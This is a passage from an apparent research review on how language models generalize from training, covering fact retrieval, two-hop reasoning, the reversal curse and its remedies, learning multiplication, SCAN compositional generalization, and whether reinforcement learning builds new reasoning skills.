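A model can fail to retrieve even a single memorised fact when asked, although everything so far assumes that it succeeds. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on invented biographies, one per person, with the facts always in the same order. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people. The models had memorised the other half's biographies but could answer almost no questions about them, regardless of model size or training length.

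The failure went away when the pretraining text contained several paraphrases of each biography or gave the facts in a different order. Using probes, Allen-Zhu and Li could read a person's attributes almost directly from the model's internal state at the person's name after varied training, but after repetitive training the information was spread over the other words of the biography. If the employer always follows the same sentences about birthplace and university, a model can predict it from the whole passage without associating it with the name.

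Varying the text for only some people, whom Allen-Zhu and Li call celebrities, also made facts about everyone else easier to retrieve. Mixing questions about half of the people into training from the start gave 86.6% accuracy on the other half. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) derives a related condition mathematically. Facts can remain inaccessible unless fine-tuning covers enough of the ways pretraining expressed the relations, though fine-tuning doesn't have to revisit every stored fact.

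The Spouses models were trained on thirty wordings of each item and passed the single-fact questions, so they had overcome this obstacle. But a milder version of it may exist, in which a model can answer questions about a fact but can't use it for anything else. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) calls such facts *inert* for the task in question, and calls facts that do support further learning *active*.

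To tell them apart, Mehri and Schütze attached new labels to things that models had already learned about. For example, they might assign a crab to Europe and a zebra to Asia, and then teach a model that the emblem of Paris in a certain novel is a crab, without mentioning continents. If the model then gives Munich a crab too, it must be using what it had already learned about where Munich is.

The researchers did this for 70 relations in 11 models. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's internal state at the place name. Within each model, this readability correlated with success on the new labels at *r* = 0.87 to 0.92. The model's ability to recall the original fact correlated with success at only 0.63 to 0.74. Readability still correlated with success at 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers adjusted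 for recall, the number of answers, the number of training examples and how common the subjects were in pretraining text.

The probe also partly predicted the models' mistakes. Mehri and Schütze could attribute 21.5% of the mistakes to the probe's top three answers, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the mistakes. For the original model's own top three answers, the share was 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

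This weakens the usual check of whether a model can recall each fact on its own. If recall is a poor guide to whether a model can use a fact, the facts about Russ and Hay may have been unusable even though the model could recall them. Mehri and Schütze's study doesn't establish this, because all its underlying facts were natural, its task was relabelling rather than two-hop questions, and a correlation doesn't show that readability causes success.

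Some of the natural relations in the study also generalized much better than others, so learning a fact in pretraining doesn't guarantee that a model can build on it. These differences might explain why accuracy varied so much between the 17 datasets that paired an invented fact with a natural one. If so, accuracy should be highest where the natural fact is easiest to decode with a linear probe.

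### What a pretrained model already has in place

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) studied what a model carries over from pretraining when it learns a new fact. They fine-tuned OLMo-7b on the fact that John Doe lives in Tokyo, then tested whether it would predict that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. In a second dataset, the new fact was the second step of the inference instead of the first. The model learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and was asked for the mayor of the city that contains Sensoji temple.

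Both kinds of combination worked to some degree, although the researchers trained the model only on the single facts. The measure was lenient because it recorded how highly the model ranked the correct answer among the possible ones and didn't require the model to produce it. But even the loss of the Spouses models showed no sign of the right city, so the lenient measure probably doesn't explain the difference.

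Feng and colleagues distinguish three groups of components: *informative* components store the new fact, *upstream* components turn the question into a form that retrieves it, and *downstream* components turn the retrieved fact into the answer. When the new fact came first, the model relied on a copy in the early and middle layers, at the position of John Doe's name. When it came second, the model relied on a copy in the late layers, at the end of the question.

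The researchers confirmed this by restricting which layers fine-tuning could change. When they fine-tuned only the early layers, the model could use the new fact as a first hop but not as a second. Fine-tuning only the late layers had the opposite effect. *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, which copies selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original, also found two routes for retrieving a new fact, one at the entity's name and one at the last word before the answer.

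Feng and colleagues propose that a model acquires the upstream and downstream components in pretraining, when it reads the consequences of facts it already knows. For example, if a model knows where David Beckham lives and then reads something that follows from it, being able to retrieve the stored fact helps. If so, the order of the training data should matter. Consistent with this, models trained further on invented material failed to generalize when all the consequences came before the facts. But order can't be the whole problem in the Spouses experiment, because researchers who taught the single facts first and the two-hop examples afterwards reported no improvement.

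### One new fact and one old one

Any explanation of the Spouses failure also has to allow for the successes, in which a model combined one invented fact with one natural fact. Taken at face value, none of the accounts above gets all three cases right:

| | Two new facts | New fact first, known fact second | Known fact first, new fact second |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What happened in pretrained models** | Chance | Partial success | Partial success |
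| Fine-tuning leaves new facts inert | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Each fact needs practice in its own position (Johnston and colleagues) | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Only the second fact needs practice in its position (Zhang and colleagues) | Failure | Success | Failure |
| Fine-tuning stores new facts in both early and late layers (Feng and colleagues) | Success | Success | Success |

Zhang and colleagues' account fits the middle column well, where the model had probably already used the known fact as a second hop during pretraining, but it fits the last column poorly, because the model had never practised using the new fact about Tokyo's mayor as a second hop. Feng and colleagues' results account for that case but make the original failure harder to explain. If fine-tuning stores usable copies of a new fact in both the early and late layers, Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace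 should both have been where the model needed them.

The bridge entity may have to be familiar. In the successful cases it was an entity such as Tokyo or Python, which the model had seen in many contexts. The model probably represents Tokyo in much the same way whether the text names the city or only implies it, so a new fact about Tokyo is available either way. By contrast, the model knew only two facts about Hay. This explanation would fit all three columns, but it is a conjecture, and familiarity can't be enough in every model. The bridges in Zhang and colleagues' toy experiment were familiar too, with about twenty facts each, and the model still couldn't use a second fact that it had seen only in isolation. Perhaps larger pretrained models store new facts in their late layers and the toy model doesn't, but it is unclear why they would differ.

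In the existing experiments, whenever both facts were new, the bridge between them was new as well. The conjecture would be easy to test by teaching a model that Kevin lives in Tokyo and that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, then asking who is the mayor of Kevin's city. Both facts would be new, but the bridge, Tokyo, would be familiar. Success would mean that the Spouses failure was largely due to an unfamiliar bridge, and that a company teaching a model new facts about well-known places or products has less reason to worry that the model will fail to combine them. Failure would suggest that the model needs at least one of the facts to come from pretraining.

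Training settings may matter too, and they also differed between Balesni and colleagues' failed and successful experiments. Feng and colleagues often saw new facts generalize only at certain learning rates, and they focused on the rates where this happened most reliably. Part of the difference between fine-tuned and pretrained facts may therefore come from how large the weight updates were.

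## How general is the failure to reverse a learned fact?

Balesni and colleagues cited the reversal curse as a precedent for the two-hop failure. The reversal curse has held up better than the two-hop failure, although researchers have found several ways to avoid it.

### Uriah Hawthorne and "Abyssal Melodies"

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 invent celebrities and descriptions, and paired them at random. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 with the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order used, for a total of 3,600 documents.

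The largest GPT-3 model gave these results on new wordings:

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.)

The model could say who composed "Abyssal Melodies" but not what its composer, Uriah Hawthorne, was known for. To look for partial learning, Berglund and colleagues also tested the name-first facts by comparing the probability of the right name, given the description, with that of a random name. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs, three for each of four model sizes. Thirty facts might be too few to reveal a small effect, but in 11 of the runs the right name was on average slightly less probable than the random one, so the results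 don't suggest a small increase that the test missed.

To help the models succeed, the team tested 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size on the smallest GPT-3 model and 12 on Llama-7b, and enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents. They also trained Llama models on instructions about how to answer particular questions. The models followed an instruction more than 80% of the time when it gave the question before the answer, but less than 7% of the time when it gave the answer first, which is about what they could get by guessing a related answer.

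The experiment also included a control that put the fact in the prompt, and GPT-3 models of every size then reversed it at least 96% of the time. The models could interpret the questions and make the inference, so the failure was in retrieving the fact from the weights.

### Evidence from pretraining

To test whether the reversal curse affects natural facts, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then asked it to name a child of each parent, such as Tom Cruise for Mary Lee Pfeiffer. GPT-4 named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs, counting a pair as a success if any of ten attempts was right. The average for a single attempt was 28%.

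This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning result because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text put the parent first. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private people, which would make it fail even if it could reverse the fact. But the first Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child. A score well above zero is compatible with the reversal curse, since some of the text presumably put the parent first.

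Two other 2023 studies strengthened the case that the failure also occurs in pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on invented facts and found that the models could not reverse them at all. Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training documents influenced the outputs of pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. Documents that mentioned two things in the same order as the test had far more influence than those that mentioned them in the opposite order. The method relies on approximations, and the models were private, but the study has almost none of the weaknesses of a fine-tuning experiment.

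Much newer models still show a gap on natural facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models did worse on questions that reversed the order in which the article mentioned the two parts of the fact, but they did no worse on these questions when they could choose from a list of answers.

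### Choosing an answer from a list

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with the fictional celebrities in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned six open models and tested them in the reverse direction, giving them descriptions for facts they had learned name first. The models produced the right name less than 4% of the time, but picked it from four options 65% to 78% of the time.

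Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the models understand that the two halves of a fact are equivalent. Their other results support a simpler explanation. Given four names to choose from, a model can recall the description that goes with each and pick the name whose description matches. It only has to recall facts from name to description, the direction it learned, so it never has to reverse them.

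If this is right, models should do badly on multiple-choice questions about facts they learned description first, because recalling the description from the name is the hard direction for those facts. The models tested scored only 22% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, even when the question gave the description and asked for the name, as in training. The same models scored 85% to 94% on these description-to-name questions when no options were given. When Lin and colleagues had four of the models write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name in at least 70% of cases, whether the question gave the name or the description.

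Multiple choice therefore made the task easier for one set of facts and harder for the other. The results show that name-first facts are more useful than the open questions suggest, but they are weak evidence that models can reverse those facts. The same explanation may apply to Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning before answering helped most with rare facts and reverse questions, since a model that can write or think at length can propose candidates and check each one.

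### The same facts in the prompt

In their control, Berglund and colleagues gave the model one fact at a time, which made the task much easier than finding that fact among thousands of documents. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They put the whole celebrity dataset into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash and fine-tuned another copy of the model on the same data. For each description, they checked whether the model gave the right name a higher probability than three wrong ones.

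The model given the data in its prompt got nearly everything right, while the fine-tuned model scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing. Lampinen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model always chose names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description.

Such a strong preference could hide a weak link between the description and the right name. A better test keeps the name fixed and changes the description. Berglund and colleagues did this in one small experiment on Llama-7b, using a single fact and training an artificial prompt instead of the weights. The right description made the name no more likely than unrelated descriptions did.

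Putting the data in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning when the facts were comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". A smaller Gemini model sometimes did worse with the data in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini models, so the size of the advantage may differ for other models.

They also fine-tuned a model on 2,200 short articles about a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects, with the words replaced by invented ones. With fine-tuning alone, the model did better than chance on reversed facts. This may not be true reversal, because other facts can point to the same answer. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second fact may help it guess that eagles are birds. Real knowledge is full of such connections, so a failure on isolated facts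 probably exaggerates how often the reversal curse matters in practice.

Lampinen and colleagues then used what the model can do with text in its prompt to improve the training data. They had a model rephrase each sentence and draw inferences from the documents, and added the results to the fine-tuning set. Reversal accuracy on the celebrity data rose to about the level reached with the data in the prompt. But the instructions for rephrasing included examples of reversals, so the new training text could state the facts the other way round. The added text raised accuracy without making the model better at reversing what it learned.

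### Changing what the model has to predict

Other researchers have tried to remove the reversal curse by changing how models are trained. In 2024, Golovneva and colleagues trained models on both ordinary and reversed text, and Lv and colleagues let the model use the words on both sides of a gap to fill it in. Both approaches reduced the failure, which raised the question of what the model had learned.

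*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied the failure to reverse learned facts using two kinds of masked training. BERT, an older model that reads in both directions, filled in blanked-out words. Gemma 3, an ordinary left-to-right model, saw a sentence with a blank followed by the complete sentence, and learned to predict the complete one. On the celebrity data, BERT scored 86.4% on reversed questions and Gemma 45.0%, compared with about zero for ordinary training.

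The success depended on sometimes blanking out the name during training. With "Daphne Barrington" blanked out of "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the model had to work out the name from the description, as the reversed question requires. When the researchers never blanked out the name, reversal accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they tried this.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for signs that the repaired models stored each fact once, in a form that served both directions. They compared a model's internal state when answering a question with its state when answering the reverse. The two states were far apart, and a linear probe couldn't reliably distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to some other fact. This suggests that the models had stored two separate entries, though the two directions could still be linked in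 a more complicated way that a linear probe would miss.

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain how such entries could form. A *masked diffusion model* writes text by filling in blanks in any order, and it trains by recovering words that the developers have hidden at random. Jeon and colleagues analyse a model with one layer. In it, the support that a visible word B gives to the answer A is

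*α* × *Y*(A, B)

where *α* is how much attention the model pays to B, and *Y*(A, B) is how strongly it has learned to answer A on seeing B. Left-to-right training on "A is B" raises *Y*(B, A) and never changes *Y*(A, B). Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the model becomes certain of B given A while its probability of A given B stays at the level of a random guess. Masked training sometimes hides A, and this raises *Y*(A, B). The reversed question puts the words in a different order, but order affects only *α*, so the model can use the same stored value.

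The theory fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding, because *Y*(A, B) and *Y*(B, A) are separate numbers and masked training has to raise both. The theory also matched results from small trained models. A one-layer masked model correctly answered 34% to 56% of reversed questions, depending on the length of the text, while a one-layer standard model answered none correctly.

Jeon and colleagues then fine-tuned larger models on facts in one order. The table gives their accuracy in the other:

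| Model | Type | Trained from parent to child | Trained from child to parent | T-REx (facts about many kinds of thing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Masked diffusion | 48.3% | 43.7% | 81.5% |
| Dream 7B | Masked diffusion | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard | 15.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Standard | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Standard | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

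Llama's 15.9% is probably less of an exception than it looks, because the families come from Berglund and colleagues' list of real celebrities and the test asked for a celebrity's parent, the direction that models already handled well without fine-tuning. Pretraining may also explain some of the masked models' success, so the one-layer comparison is less confounded.

### Reversal without reversed training

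*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a successful training method that, unlike the earlier ones, doesn't reward the model for producing A when it sees B. The method adds statements that seem to carry no information, such as "The name of Bob is Bob", to a standard model's training data.

An example with one couple shows why this could help. Suppose the model has learned that Alice's husband is Bob. A table of numbers records how strongly each name supports each answer:

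| | Given Alice | Given Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer Alice** | *d*₁ | *x* |
| **Answer Bob** | 1 | *d*₂ |

The 1 is the fact the model learned, and *x* is its reverse. Among the tables that fit the training data, training favours the one with the smallest *nuclear norm*, which is a measure of how complex the table is. With only the husband fact to fit, the smallest norm comes from setting *d*₁, *d*₂ and *x* to zero, so the model learns nothing about the reverse. The identity statements push *d*₁ and *d*₂ up. If both equal 1, the norm for *x* between 0 and 1 is

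√((1 − *x*)² + 4)

which is smallest at *x* = 1. Filling in the reverse fact now makes the table simpler. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this for a one-layer transformer, assuming among other things that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband".

They then fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 randomly paired couples. Training on the husband facts alone gave 0% accuracy on the reversed questions. Adding the identity statements raised this to about 50%, even though no training item said that Bob's wife was Alice.

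The method is fragile, though. It failed with the plain statement "The name of Alice is Alice" and worked only with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", a difference that the theorem doesn't predict. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, but only 10% for three-token names. The model also tended to learn a shortcut, answering that the wife of Bob was Bob.

The effect of name length fits an earlier result. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained standard transformers from scratch on facts about invented entities, some in both directions and some in only one. When each entity was a single symbol with its own internal vector, the models learned to reverse the one-way facts, usually ranking the right answer at or near the top. Their mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank) was 0.81 to 0.98.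 When each entity had a two-token name, every version of the standard model they tried had 0.0% accuracy.

Wang and Sun suggest that a model represents a person differently when it reads their name than when it is about to write it, similar to the mismatch that may prevent two-hop reasoning. They also suggest that learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about others with similar names. A redesigned model that predicted internal representations instead of words could reverse facts to some extent, and adding a component that kept similar names apart improved its performance further.

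Training a model on other facts in both directions isn't enough by itself to make it reverse a fact it has seen in only one. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a standard model from scratch on 20,000 facts, all but 200 of them in both directions, and it still failed on the reverse of those 200.

### Does a repaired score refute the claim?

A remedy is evidence against an absence claim only if it supplies something other than what the claim says is missing. Berglund and colleagues' claim was that training on "A is B" doesn't teach a model to produce A from B. A model that succeeds after training on "B is A" is no counterexample. So the useful thing to ask about each remedy is whether it rewarded the model for producing A from B:

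| What the researchers changed | Did training reward producing A from B? | Result on reversed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Added the model's own inferences to the data (Lampinen and colleagues) | Yes, where the inferences included reversals | Near the top of the scale |
| Blanked out words in the training text (Coda-Forno and colleagues) | Yes | 45% to 86% on the celebrity data, 0% without blanking out A |
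| Added identity statements (Ma and colleagues) | No | About 50%, but 10% for three-token names |
| Gave each entity a single symbol (Wang and Sun) | Only for other facts | Mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98 |

The first two remedies support the original claim. The result without blanking is especially good evidence, because omitting blanking removes only the signal that is necessary under that claim, and the remedy then fails. The other two remedies refute a stronger claim that many people inferred from the early experiments, that a standard transformer can never reverse a fact unless its training data include the reverse.

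The evidence still supports a narrower claim about standard left-to-right models that learn about people and things through ordinary names. If the training text always puts A before B, and no related facts or specially designed statements give the model another way to get from B to A, the model will do about as well as chance when it has to produce A from B. This applies when it must answer immediately, without a list of candidates, the fact in its prompt, or any written reasoning. The result has held in fine-tuning and in training from scratch, for models from a single layer to 175 billion parameters. Outsiders can't test it as cleanly on the leading companies' largest models, because they would need to know every training document that mentions both A and B.

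### Why this result carried over better than the two-hop one

Berglund et al. and Balesni et al. used much the same controls, and several people worked on both papers, so better controls don't explain the difference.

Unlike the broad two-hop claim, the reversal claim applies only to facts that the training data states in one order. If a model can name a celebrity when given their parent, it probably read the fact in that order, which is consistent with the claim. The two-hop claim was about what models can do, so one success with a natural fact was enough to refute it.

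The other difference is that pretraining may give a model the practice it needs to use a familiar fact as the second step of a question, but it helps much less with reversal. Reading thousands of facts in both orders doesn't seem to teach a standard model to reverse a new one, so each fact needs its own reversed text or some other way to get from B to A.

Berglund and colleagues also suggested a plausible mechanism in 2023, which is that an update on "A is B" depends only on predicting B from A, so it doesn't directly train the model to predict A from B. That reasoning applies to any left-to-right training, whether the facts are invented or natural, and the masking experiments later confirmed its main prediction. Ma and colleagues' result shows that this doesn't rule out learning the reverse, since an update can store it as a side effect. So far, researchers have had to design the training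 data carefully to produce that side effect.

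## What does failure to learn a procedure from synthetic examples show?

A model has to retrieve stored facts to reverse or combine them. Long multiplication needs little retrieval beyond the times table, and the hard part is carrying out the right steps in the right order on numbers the model has never seen. When a model fails at such a task after training on many examples, people often conclude that it has matched patterns in the examples and can't learn the underlying rule. Researchers have made such claims about multiplication, about following simple commands, and about whether reinforcement learning gives models new skills. In each case, other researchers got better results by changing the training.

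### Multiplying without written steps

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems paired only with their answers. The largest were three digits by three and four digits by two. GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones.

To fix this, the team taught GPT-3 to write out every step, but it again did almost perfectly on the sizes it had practised and failed completely on larger ones. They also trained for much longer, in case the model would generalize late, as grokked transformers do. The longer training cost $50,000 for the version without written steps and made no difference.

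Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers solve such problems largely by matching them to pieces of calculations from the training data. They found that the partial calculations behind correct answers had appeared in training more often than those behind wrong answers. This is only a correlation, and the common calculations may also be the easy ones. They also trained GPT2-XL from scratch on 90 million multiplication problems with numbers of up to four digits, and it failed even on three-digit problems, which were within its training range.

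A year later, a much smaller model multiplied much longer numbers. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, to write out its steps. For 12 × 34, it would write 48 + 360 before the answer, 408. They then deleted eight tokens from the start of the steps with each pass through the data, until only the question and answer remained. The table gives the share of products that models got exactly right without writing any steps:

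| Model | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, trained on answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, steps removed gradually | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| MathGLM-2B, trained on answers only | 95% | 90% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4, given five examples in the prompt | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Memorization can't explain the 99% accuracy, because the model trained on only 808,000 nine-digit problems, about one in a trillion of those that exist. The written solution to a nine-digit problem takes 246 tokens, but the model has only 12 layers, so it must have learned to do many of the steps in parallel.

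Deng and colleagues' result refutes the idea that a transformer can't do a long multiplication without writing out the steps. It doesn't refute the main finding of Dziri and colleagues, that models trained on small problems fail on larger ones, because Deng and colleagues tested their models only on numbers of the same length as those in training.

The method was also easy to get wrong. On seven-digit problems, training failed when the team removed the steps 16 tokens at a time instead of eight, and removing them from the end worked much worse than from the beginning. In one pair of nine-digit runs that differed only in the random seed, one model learned the task and the other never did, so a team that ran only the second seed would have gotten a negative result.

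A non-transformer network has generalized from multiplying short numbers to multiplying long ones. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, trained a 321-parameter network on binary numbers of two to six digits, and it made no mistakes in tests with numbers of up to 4,096 digits. The network repeatedly applies one small rule to a grid of numbers. But the setup made the task much easier, because the grid already contained the product of every pair of digits and the training examples were single steps of the correct procedure. Transformers trained on the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids.

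### Why ordinary training gets stuck

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained two copies of the same two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers. One copy learned from examples with intermediate steps that were gradually removed during training, and it reached 100% accuracy. The other was trained on answers alone and got less than 1% of the products right. A 12-layer version trained on answers alone did no better.

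To see what goes wrong, number the digits from the right, starting at zero, and call them *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on in the first number and *b*₀, *b*₁ and so on in the second. The running total for digit *k* of the answer is

*t*ₖ = (the sum of *a*ᵢ × *b*ⱼ over all pairs with *i* + *j* = *k*) + the carry from digit *k* − 1

The last digit of *t*ₖ goes into the answer, and the rest carries over to the next total. For 12 × 34, the totals are 2 × 4 = 8, then 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, then 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which is 4, so the answer is 408. In a four-digit problem, the rightmost digit of the answer depends on one product, but the fourth from the right depends on ten, including those that affect it only through carries.

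The model trained on answers alone quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right. It never learned the four in between. By then only these four still produced errors, so all the training signal came from them, yet the error stopped falling. Bai and colleagues describe this as a *local optimum*, a state that small changes to the weights can't improve. The model still got about 81% of individual digits right, which a score based on whole answers doesn't show.

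In the successful copy, by contrast, the first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the products at earlier positions in the text, and the second layer collected the ones it needed. When the researchers added an objective that rewarded a new model for representing the running totals, it reached 99% without seeing written steps. They take this as confirmation of their explanation, but the extra objective gives the model the hardest part of the calculation, which would probably help whatever the cause of the failure. The comparison between the two copies is better evidence, because they had the same architecture.

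Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, had already found a remedy that involves no intermediate results. They changed how the model represents the positions of digits, and a model with 100 million parameters learned to multiply numbers of up to 12 digits almost perfectly from 300,000 examples. With the usual training, they report, such a model fails at four digits. (According to Deng and colleagues, the training data also mixed shorter and longer problems.)

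### Whether the weights exist and whether training finds them

An architecture can *represent* a procedure if some setting of its weights carries it out. Whether a particular training method finds such a setting is a separate question. So is what the finished model does in a given test. Different evidence answers each question:

| Question | What would show that the answer is yes | What would show that the answer is no |
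|---|---|---|
| Can the architecture represent the procedure? | One network of that kind that carries it out | A proof that covers every setting of the weights |
| Does this training method find it? | A successful run | Failures across many seeds and settings, for this method only |
| Does this trained model carry it out? | Success on new problems | A tight upper limit on its accuracy, for this kind of test only |

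A failed training run is poor evidence that an architecture can't represent a solution. Bai and colleagues trained two copies of a model, and one scored less than 1%. That copy could have represented the solution, because the other copy did.

Whether training finds a solution can also depend on the network's random starting point. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) cites an experiment by Liska and colleagues, who trained otherwise identical networks from different starting points on a task that required composing functions. Only a few learned to compose.

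### Learning to "jump twice"

In 2018, Lake and Baroni introduced SCAN, a set of simple commands that a network has to translate into sequences of actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. They tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time. The networks were almost perfect when Lake and Baroni divided the commands at random between training and testing, according to the summary in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019). The networks did very poorly when the test required longer action sequences than the training data, or when they had to combine a word they had learned on its own with others.

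In the best-known of these tests, the training data includes "walk", "run" and "look" in all sorts of commands but "jump" only by itself. The network then has to carry out commands such as "jump twice". A person who learns a new verb can do this immediately. In *Generalization without systematicity*, Lake and Baroni concluded that the best neural networks of the time still seemed to lack this ability, and that this probably helps explain why networks need so much training data.

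One objection is that nothing in the training data shows that "jump" behaves like "walk". A network can fit every example by treating "jump" as a special word that only appears alone. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes the failure to networks memorising real biases in the training set. Its network, designed to handle word order and word meaning separately, did substantially better. That success is compatible with the original claim, because the researchers built in part of what ordinary networks had failed to learn.

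Lake and Baroni also criticized their own test. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), they and Loula used words that the network had already seen in many combinations, and held back only a particular arrangement, such as "jump around right". They found considerably more evidence of systematic generalization, but still judged that the networks had not learned to compose.

Improvements that come from changing routine settings are harder to reconcile with the claim. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás and colleagues (2021) sharply improved transformers' scores on tests of this kind by changing how the model encodes position, when training stops, and other details that papers often mention only in passing. None of these changes adds the missing combinations to the training data or builds a grammar into the model. The stopping rule matters because researchers usually stop training when accuracy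 levels off on problems like those in the training set, and accuracy on new combinations may still be rising at that point. A team following good practice could therefore stop too early to see the model succeed on new combinations.

In 2023, Lake and Baroni themselves succeeded with a standard transformer and a different training regime. The network practised on a long series of small tasks instead of one fixed set of commands. The words kept changing meaning across these tasks, so the network had to work out each meaning from a few examples and then combine it with others. Standard networks can therefore learn to compose new words when they practise doing so in training.

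One claim still holds: if a word appears in only one kind of sentence in a fixed dataset, a network trained on that dataset in the usual way can't be relied on to use the word in other kinds. Even this depends on settings that nobody in 2018 had reason to think important.

### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen existing skills?

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts problems, a checker grades the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Because training can only reinforce what the model already sometimes produces, the method may seem unable to teach anything new.

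Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained by reinforcement learning beat the originals with one attempt, but the originals caught up and then overtook them when given enough attempts. On one set of maths problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved around 9% more within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's reasoning for the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school maths questions, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

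They concluded that current methods make good reasoning more frequent without creating new kinds of it, but suggested that better exploration or larger-scale training might change the result.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspected that the choice of problems had affected the finding. If a model can already solve a problem within a few hundred attempts, reinforcement learning puts little pressure on it to learn anything new. They invented 25 functions that change a string of letters. One puts marks around each letter, and another removes repeated letters. They gave the functions meaningless names, such as func_16, so that the model couldn't infer from the names what the functions did.

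Llama 3.1 8B first learned each function separately. The researchers then trained copies of it on problems with some of the functions and tested them on combinations of the others. The model could write out its reasoning, so the experiment did not test latent reasoning. Training on single-function problems raised accuracy on such problems to about 90%, but accuracy on combinations of three or more functions stayed near zero. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two raised accuracy on combinations of three from 5% to about 30%, and on combinations of four from 1% to 15%.

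Fine-tuning the model on correct solutions to the same two-function problems did much worse, raising accuracy on combinations of three by less than one percentage point. The skill learned by reinforcement also carried over to a number puzzle called Countdown, where a model that had learned the basic operations but had never trained on combining them reached 35% on problems with three operations.

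Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, removed uncertainty about the pretraining data by using a small transformer whose pretraining data they knew completely. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Imitating correct solutions helped only at first. This result makes it less likely that the contrast Yuan and colleagues found came from one poorly tuned baseline.

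A model needs some initial ability before reinforcement learning can teach it new skills. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained directly on chains of five string operations never produced a correct answer, so it received no reward and learned nothing. After a short period of supervised training on combinations, reinforcement learning improved it steadily, even though only 77% of the answers in the supervised training were correct. Similarly, in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five small algebra problems helped only if the model had already seen worked chains of two.

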